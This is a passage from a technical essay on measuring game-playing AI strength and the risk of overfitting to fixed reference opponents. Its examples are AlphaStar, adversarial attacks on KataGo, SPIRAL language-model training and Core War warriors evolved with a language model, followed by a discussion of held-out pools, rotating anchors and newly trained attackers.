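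| Terran | 18 | 6048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 | 5835 | 99.76% |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, the highest of the game's seven leagues. The imitation-trained agents had an average rating of 3699, higher than that of 84% of players, so training in AlphaStar's own league had improved play against people as well as against other agents.

DeepMind calculated the final ratings by treating each human opponent's rating as fixed and finding the AlphaStar rating that made the results most likely. The opponents served as anchors, although people can change how they play. DeepMind checked the method on 200 recent games by Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player, and got a rating of 6334, compared with his Battle.net average of 6336.

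With the win formula that Vinyals and colleagues give, the standard error of a rating after thirty games is about 130 points if the games are even, and somewhat more for the Protoss agent, which won most of its games. Luck could partly explain the order of the three races. AlphaStar's high rank is more certain, because a rating 300 points below the Zerg agent's would still be in the top 0.5%.

In these games, AlphaStar played many people who mostly did not know they were facing it. Vinyals and colleagues state that the conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". DeepMind ended a test of a mid-training version early, while its rating was still rising, because the version's anonymity was compromised after 50 games.

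An earlier match had already shown why repeated play matters. In December 2018, a preliminary version of AlphaStar won five games against TLO and five against another professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* describes a live game the following month, which MaNa won by exploiting the agent's failure to manage its units sensibly. This was a different version with a more restricted view of the map, so its loss does not prove that the December agent had the same weakness. MaNa later told DeepMind that he could still spot some weaknesses in the final version.

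### The cannon rush

Huang and colleagues report that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies in the Battle.net replays that DeepMind published. One such strategy was the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds gun turrets in or beside the opponent's base early in the game. Huang and colleagues think AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively, so it lacked information about what its opponent was doing.

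The number of games AlphaStar lost to uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush is not reported. Only Protoss players can cannon rush, and the final Protoss agent lost three of its 14 games against Protoss, so it lost at most three games to that strategy. Any other losses to it must have involved earlier versions or AlphaStar's other races. If the final Protoss agent had won one of its five defeats, its rating would have been about 80 points higher. A serious weakness has a limited effect on a rating if few opponents try to exploit it, but opponents who know about it can exploit it in every game.

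A cannon rush was also one of the 17 strategies DeepMind had picked for its Validation Agents, but people still beat AlphaStar with it. One possible reason is that the main agents never learned to beat that Validation Agent. The published chart would not show this, because it gives only the share of strategies beaten.

The Validation Agent may also have played the strategy badly. AlphaStar's training rewarded an agent for building roughly the same things as the strategy, in the same order. Huang and colleagues found that agents could earn much of this reward by making the common units and leaving out the crucial ones. They tested six uncommon build orders, and agents trained with AlphaStar's reward never produced the last item in any of them. Agents produced the last item 50% to 80% of the time when the reward stopped at the first mistake and an extra penalty guided them towards the correct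 item. These agents trained for only 400 million steps, so DeepMind's Validation Agents may have learned their strategies better. But a developer who builds a test opponent to follow a strategy should check that it does so, and that it plays the strategy well enough to be dangerous.

A hand-picked list of strategies also includes only those that the people who chose them thought of. DeepMind's Validation Agents used the same network design and source of human games as AlphaStar, so they were less likely to play in ways its main agents had never seen. Testing against people and other developers' programs reduces this problem but cannot cover every possible strategy.

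### Reporting the worst result

Readers can miss an agent's weakness if the developer publishes only its average win rate, even when the set of opponents is good. Huang and colleagues tested the main agent from their copy of AlphaStar against every saved agent in two leagues, playing 100 games per pairing. It won 70.2% of its games on average but only 1% against its worst opponent. ROA-Star's main agent won 84.1% on average and 44% in its worst match-up. The AlphaStar copy had trained for only about 5% as many steps as DeepMind's, so its 1% does not apply to the original.

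Luck tends to make the lowest of many measured win rates too low, just as it tends to make the highest of many noisy ratings too high. If an agent had a true win rate of 60% against each of 50 opponents and played 100 games against each, its lowest measured win rate would average about 49%, so luck cannot explain a result of 1%.

Huang and colleagues reported results against four other opponents separately. They trained these opponents to follow particular strategies, much as DeepMind had trained its Validation Agents, and tested two versions of the AlphaStar copy against them. One version also had a network trained to predict the opponent's strategy, and earned a reward for useful scouting.

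| Opponent's strategy | AlphaStar copy's win rate | Win rate with strategy prediction and scouting reward |
|---|---|---|
| Void Ray push | 54% | 60% |
| Early hidden Dark Shrine | 50% | 56% |
| Stalker attack | 22% | 52% |
| Disruptor push | 48% | 58% |

By DeepMind's standard of winning more than half the games, the first version beat one of the four strategies and the second beat all four. This standard overstates the first version's weakness, because two of the three match-ups it didn't win were almost even and only the Stalker attack was a serious problem.

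Huang and colleagues also let three professional players look for weaknesses in ROA-Star. Each played 20 games against the same frozen agent and could study replays between games. The agent beat Cyan 12–8 and drew 10–10 with both Jieshi and MacSed. It had won the first best-of-five series against all three, so it won at most seven of the last fifteen games against Jieshi and against MacSed. Huang and colleagues conclude that the players found no strategy that could beat the agent consistently. The results are consistent with that, but a five-game match would have made the agent look stronger than it did after 20 games.

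*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), a later DeepMind benchmark for agents that learn only from a fixed collection of human games, scores agents partly on their worst result. Each finished agent plays seven fixed opponents, one built-in bot and six reference agents, and receives an Elo rating and a robustness score. The robustness score is defined as one minus the minimum win rate. If that means the tested agent's own win rate, a higher score indicates a worse agent.

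The benchmark's rules forbid developers from collecting new games for training, so an agent cannot train against the seven opponents. Developers may still play test games to choose settings. Mathieu and colleagues used only the built-in bot for this, partly because games against it took far fewer computing resources, and kept the six reference agents for the final test. The built-in bot also counts towards the final Elo rating, so one of the seven opponents is not fully held out.

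## What happens when candidates are trained against a frozen opponent

The developers of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar wanted strong players, and overfitting to reference opponents was only a side risk. Other researchers have trained or selected programs specifically to beat a fixed opponent in Go, text games for language models and the programming game Core War, then tested those programs against different opponents. The programs improved greatly against their fixed opponents but much less against others.

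### An attacker trained against frozen KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes the most extreme case. The researchers froze KataGo's strongest network of 2022 and trained an adversary network on games against it. In self-play a network learns from both sides' moves, but the adversary learned only from its own so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary searched ahead, it ran KataGo's network on each position to predict the reply. Anyone with a copy of a frozen program can predict its replies this way without reading its weights.

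An untrained network loses almost every game to a strong program, so the adversary started against an early, weak version of KataGo. It moved to a stronger version each time it won more than half its games. Once it reached the newest version, the researchers increased KataGo's search in stages, up to 131,072 visits per move.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the strict scoring rules for computer Go. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

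They repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got a different adversary. This one leads KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The new adversary also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Implied rating lead |
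|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | no finite figure |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% | 623 |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% | 263 |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% | 164 |

The adversary is still a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it as both Black and White. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

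### Where KataGo alone would place the attacker

The researchers estimate that KataGo with 512 visits would be rated about 4,500 on the scale used for professional players, where the top human was then rated 3,845. KataGo is stronger with 4,096 visits. If a developer used the 4,096-visit version as the only anchor and fixed its rating at 4,500, the adversary would be rated 5,123, almost 1,300 points above the best human player. More games would reduce the standard error of about 34 points, but they would not bring the rating closer to the adversary's general strength.

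The figure of 4,500 is rough. It comes from a chain of comparisons that begins with ELF OpenGo's 20 wins over professionals, and it relies on the assumption that rating differences add up, which can fail badly, as the adversary shows.

Adding anchors of the same strength would only partly correct the adversary's rating. Suppose KataGo and four other anchors are all rated 4,500, and the adversary plays each equally often. It wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo and loses every game against the other four. Its overall score of 19.5% gives it a rating of 4,253, still about 400 points above the best human. Any player far below 4,500 would lose every game to those four anchors, so we cannot use the losses to tell a weak professional from a beginner.

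A few games against an amateur-level anchor would expose the adversary. But a rule that matches candidates only with anchors near their current rating, as OpenAI's did for Dota 2, would never schedule those games. Such a rule gives precise ratings when a single number is enough to describe each player's strength. A developer who also wants to detect specialists should reserve some games for much weaker opponents, even though those games barely improve the precision of an ordinary candidate's rating.

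### Defended versions and new attackers

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023 the adversary won none of its 50 games against a new KataGo network with only 32 visits. The researchers then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, using about half as much computation as its original training, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

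In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in the same way. The first was to train KataGo networks on attack positions for a further year or so. The second was to put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of training. In each round, the copy trained against the latest attacker, and then a new attacker trained against the copy. The third was to train a Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's, in case the weakness came from the network design.

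| Program under attack | Earlier attackers' win rate | New attackers' win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 91% at 512 visits; 65% at 4,096 (a different attacker) |
| Copy of KataGo after nine rounds | a few per cent | 81% at 512 visits; 42% at 65,536 (a different attacker) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Here the earlier attackers are the frozen opponents and the defended program is the candidate. The first two programs had trained against earlier attacks, and their results against those attackers made them look almost immune, but neither withstood an attacker trained specifically against it. The vision transformer had never trained against the adversary, so its low loss rate shows only that most of the adversary's skill was specific to KataGo. Further training was still enough to adapt the attack to the vision transformer.

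Most of the new attackers used some form of the ring attack. The rings differed in size, shape and location, and in the stones inside them. A human player finds these versions about equally easy to handle, but a program that had learned to stop some of them often failed against a new one. One attacker instead got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating earlier board positions prevented KataGo from recapturing.

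The defences did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues report that the attacker with the 81% result in the table won only 4% of games when the defended program had 4,096 visits, and that the attacker's training had stopped making progress. They also find that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute. A program's record against known attackers can therefore improve quickly and still be a poor guide to its record against the next one.

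### Language models trained against fixed opponents

The Go attackers were built to exploit their opponents, whereas *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on games to improve their reasoning. The games were noughts and crosses, Kuhn Poker (a small poker game) and a simple negotiation game. In self-play, one model played both sides and learned from the results. For comparison, the researchers trained models against three fixed opponents: a player that moves at random and the language models Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite.

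| Training step | Gemini-trained model against Gemini | Self-play model against itself 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues interpret the model's rising win rate against Gemini as a sign that it was exploiting a static opponent instead of continuing to learn. The win rates alone do not show this, because a model that was improving at the games generally would also beat Gemini more often. The steady self-play win rate of 50% to 52% is equally uninformative, since the opponent is nearly a copy of the model. On the Elo scale, the Gemini-trained model gained 178 points against its opponent between steps 128 and 384. If the self-play model gained about 9 points every 16 steps, as its last two results suggest, it gained about 145 over the same period. The two scales are not comparable, but these numbers give no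 evidence that the model learned faster in self-play.

The reasoning tests are better evidence, because neither kind of run trained on them. Liu and colleagues report that training against the random player led to collapse, while training against Mistral or Gemini produced early gains that levelled off and were smaller than those from self-play. The Gemini-trained model's win rate against Gemini kept rising until at least step 384, so it was a poor guide to progress on these tests. Self-play on all three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests from 34.0% to 44.5%. Self-play on Kuhn Poker alone raised it to 43.4%, and imitating 25,000 winning games played by a larger model raised it to 39.7%.

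The result does not show that the Gemini-trained model had overfitted as the Go adversary had. A model that has learned to beat its only training opponent may simply have little left to learn from it. Playing the Gemini-trained and self-play models against each other, and both against a third opponent, would show whether the Gemini-trained model had specialised in beating Gemini or was just a weaker player.

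Some of the early improvement may also have had little to do with strategy. Before training, the same model won 17.5% of its noughts-and-crosses games against the related model Gemini-2.0-Flash, while a player choosing random moves won 24.5%. The model probably improved partly by learning to give valid moves in the required format, which it could have done against almost any opponent.

A separate comparison in *SPIRAL* shows that testing against one fixed opponent can rank models in the wrong order even when none of them trained against it. Liu and colleagues trained one specialist on each of the three games and tested the specialists on Pig Dice, which was new to them.

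| Specialist | Win rate at Pig Dice against Gemini-2.0-Flash | Win rate against the other two specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 97.6% | 56.7% |
| Kuhn Poker | 98.8% | 91.7% |
| Negotiation | 98.6% | 1.1% |

With Gemini as the only anchor, the negotiation specialist would be rated 27 points below the poker specialist and 95 above the noughts-and-crosses specialist. When the three specialists played each other, the negotiation specialist lost almost every game. Gemini was too weak at Pig Dice to separate them, which is an ordinary case of saturation. A developer who saw only the results against Gemini would have picked the right winner but ranked the negotiation specialist second instead of last.

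### Core War programs evolved against fixed targets

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which short programs, called warriors, share one simulated computer memory. Each tries to crash the others and be the last one running. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write warriors and propose changes to them. Their search kept the best warrior found so far for each of many styles of play and asked the model to change those. The model's weights stayed fixed and its instructions did not include battle results, so all the adaptation came from choosing which warriors to keep.

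In a battle of N warriors lasting T steps, warrior i scores

$$F_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{N}{T}\cdot\frac{A_{i,t}}{\sum_j A_{j,t}}$$

where A is 1 while a warrior is running and 0 once it has crashed. The surviving warriors share the points available at each step equally, so a warrior does best if it survives and crashes the others early. It defeats an opponent if it scores higher in a battle between the two.

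For the fixed-target experiment, Kumar and colleagues took 294 warriors written by people and ran a separate search of 1,000 steps against each.

| Warriors tested | Result against the 294 human-written warriors |
|---|---|
| One unaided attempt by the language model, on average | defeats 1.7% |
| The best set of eight unaided attempts | at least one defeats 22.1% |
| All the evolved warriors together | at least one defeats 89.1%, or defeats or ties 96.3% |
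| One evolved warrior, on average | defeats or ties 27.9% |

The search nearly always found a warrior that could counter its target, but the average warrior lost to almost three quarters of the human-written set. Kumar and colleagues call these warriors brittle and probably overfitted. Still, the average evolved warrior beat or tied with just over a quarter of the set, while a typical unaided attempt beat only 1.7%. Although the first figure includes ties, the gap suggests that evolving against a single opponent also improved performance against others.

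The researchers then ran 96 longer searches, each starting from one human-written warrior. In every round, the search produced a new warrior to beat the champions of earlier rounds, which stayed frozen. Versions of the search differed in how many past champions they used, from only the latest one to as many as ten. Testing against earlier opponents goes back to coevolution research in the 1990s. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller played evolved agents against their opponents' ancestors because two populations that keep adapting to each other can change continually without getting any better.

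Kumar and colleagues tested the champions on 317 human-written warriors that had not served as opponents in the search. The average share of these warriors that a champion defeated or tied rose from round to round, whether the search used one previous champion or ten. They singled out one warrior that defeated or tied 84.5% of the set, which shows what the method can produce but is not a typical result.

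Keeping a history of ten champions instead of one reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors triples among the warriors by 77%. The cause of the rise in general strength is less certain, because later rounds began with the earlier champions already in the search and so benefited from more total optimisation as well as more varied opponents. Running the same amount of search against a single fixed target would separate the two effects.

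### Training, selection and copied games

A candidate can become fitted to an anchor in several ways, and they require different kinds of access.

| How the candidate adapts | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It trains on games against the anchor | Many games, and ideally a copy of the anchor to query | The adversary trained against KataGo |
| The developer keeps whichever versions score best | Only the scores | Warriors evolved against fixed targets |
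| A person or program studies the anchor's games | Only the game records | The Go expert who copied the ring attack |

A Go expert on the research team learned the ring attack from the adversary's games and played it without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else was running on KGS. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat virtually anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits.

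The trained adversary did much worse against programs other than KataGo, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted that each opponent would reply as KataGo would. The expert had understood the general idea and could adapt it to each opponent. Publishing an anchor's losses can therefore help people beat other programs with the same weakness, including unreleased anchors.

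A candidate selected for its score against one anchor may owe that score partly to luck and partly to a real advantage against that anchor. New games against the same anchor remove only the gain from luck. A warrior that has evolved to crash one particular opponent will keep crashing it however many times a developer repeats the battle with new starting positions.

### Detecting overfitting with a second set of opponents

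Games against a held-out pool of opponents show how much of a candidate's rating gain is specific to its anchors. Suppose a candidate starts with a rating of 1500 against both its anchor pool and the held-out pool. After optimisation, its rating is 1700 against the anchor pool and 1560 against the held-out pool. About 60 points of the gain then carry over to other opponents, and about 140 are specific to the anchors.

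Measuring the candidate both before and after training matters because it may have suited one pool better from the start. The estimate of 140 points depends on four ratings. If each comes from 400 roughly even games, their errors combine to about 35 points, so a gap of 140 is clear but one of 40 could be luck. With 1,600 games per rating, the combined error falls to about 17 points.

The second set also has to differ from the first in ways that affect whether the exploit works. The Go adversary beat KataGo with and without the passing rule, and it did well against an older, large KataGo network, so it would have scored very well against a held-out pool of recent KataGo versions. It did not do well against a much earlier and smaller KataGo network, even though that network was far weaker. In another run, an adversary learned to exploit the passing rule by setting up positions in which any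 move was worse than passing. It consistently beat KataGo with the rule and lost to KataGo without it, so in that case a nearly identical opponent was enough to show that the adversary's strategy depended on the rule.

After a developer uses results from the held-out pool to discard candidates, ratings from that pool can still be useful, but a new claim about general strength needs to be tested against a different set of opponents.

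### Rotating or hiding the anchors

Replacing the anchors from time to time gives each candidate less opportunity to adapt to any one of them. With the shortest Core War history, the opponent changed every round, and general strength rose there too. But because old opponents were forgotten, the resulting warriors formed more than four times as many cycles as those that faced ten past champions. Rotation was also limited in the nine rounds of Go training, where every new attacker used some version of the ring attack and the defended program still lost to further versions.

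These experiments rotated training opponents, not the anchors of a rating scale, so they give only indirect evidence about measurement. The effect of replacing anchors is easier to calculate. If each new anchor is linked to the previous one by 400 games between evenly matched opponents, each replacement adds a standard error of about 17 points, and the total after five replacements is about 39 points.

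The link between the old and new anchors can also be biased if the developer bases it on their games against the candidate. Suppose both anchors and the candidate have a true strength of 1500, but the candidate has learned to score 76% against the old anchor. Its rating is then 1700. It scores 50% against the new anchor, so a developer who uses those games to rate the new anchor will also fix it at 1700, and the false gain of 200 points becomes a permanent part of the scale. The anchors' relative ratings should come from games against each other, or against programs that nobody has tuned to beat either of them.

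Keeping the anchor secret prevents candidates from training on it directly or running its network to predict its moves. The Go results suggest that this would stop a narrow specialist, since the adversary won only a few per cent of its games against strong programs it had not trained on. Secrecy protects the anchor less well if it shares a weakness with many other programs. KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF and the vision transformer all learned by self-play, and all were vulnerable to the ring attack.

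Developers can still select versions by score when the anchor's program is hidden. The Core War search needed only the results of battles, and a developer who can submit a thousand versions to a secret anchor gets the same information. To prevent this, the operator would have to limit the number of submissions or release only rounded or delayed scores. Secrecy also makes ratings harder to check, because outsiders can't repeat the games or confirm that the program has stayed the same. One compromise is to publish each anchor and its games when it is retired, and replace it with a new secret one. Past ratings can then be reproduced, but each new anchor has to be linked to the existing scale.

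### Larger and more varied pools

A larger pool reduces the reward for exploiting any single opponent. In the earlier example with five equal anchors, adding four opponents alongside KataGo lowered the Go adversary's rating by 870 points, though it was still far too high. The Core War results also favour variety, since a fixed target produced specialists and a growing history of opponents made cycles rarer.

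Adding more opponents of one kind helps much less. Tseng and colleagues say the two main gaps in their defences are a lack of diversity in training and poor generalisation from one attack to the next. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, but producing one takes a lot of computation. In their nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

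Scores against a varied pool are easy to compare over time as long as the pool's members and the schedule of games stay fixed. Adding an opponent changes the average score, even if the candidate stays the same. A developer can avoid this by putting new opponents in a separate list, reporting results against the old and new lists side by side, and starting a new scale only occasionally. A pool also needs more games than a single opponent. Playing 400 games against each of twenty opponents takes 8,000 games per candidate. Playing only 20 against each is not enough to find a bad match-up, because a score based on 20 games has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

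### Attackers trained against the final candidate

Any fixed pool, however varied, contains only opponents that existed before the candidate was finished. An opponent trained afterwards can target that candidate's weaknesses, as AlphaStar's exploiters did during training. The Go experiments provide the strongest evidence for this kind of test, because newly trained opponents exposed serious weaknesses in every defended program that had passed the easier test against known attackers.

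A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an attack can fail simply because the attacker trained badly. Three of the defended Go programs, from rounds five, six and eight, seemed fairly robust against the attackers trained against them. The final attacker, from round nine, also beat all three, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. They therefore started some attackers from the finished adversary and others from an early version of it that had not yet learned the ring attack. One of the attackers that started from the early version found the two-stone trick.

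These results are hard to place on a rating scale because each attacker is trained to beat one candidate. A score of 60% against one program and 40% against another may reflect the quality of the two attackers as much as that of the programs. The comparison would be fairer if every attacker had the same training method, starting network and computing budget, and the win rate were reported for that budget. The table makes a rough comparison of this kind from the Go results. It shows attackers' win rates when the program under attack had 4,096 visits per move, with training measured in days on one V100 graphics processor.

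| Program under attack | Attacker's training | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of 2022, with the passing rule | 750 days | 65% |
| KataGo of 2022, with the passing rule | 1,206 days | 94% |
| KataGo of 2022, with the passing rule | 2,223 days | 96% |
| Copy of KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 1,401 days | 4% |

By this measure, the nine rounds of defence made a large difference, but the attacker in the last row had started from the early adversary. The attacker that had developed through all nine rounds won 42% of its games against the same program, even when that program used 65,536 visits. This attacker had used more computation in total than the one in the last row, about a quarter as much as went into the defended program. A claim that a candidate is robust therefore needs to include the attacker's budget and starting point, just as a rating needs to include the name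 of its pool.

Newly trained attackers can serve as independent tests only once. After the attackers of 2023 succeeded, KataGo's developer added positions from their games to its training. From then on, games against those attackers measured how well KataGo had learned from them. Tseng and colleagues had to train another attacker to test the next version, from May 2024. It won 56% of its games against KataGo playing at 65,536 visits.
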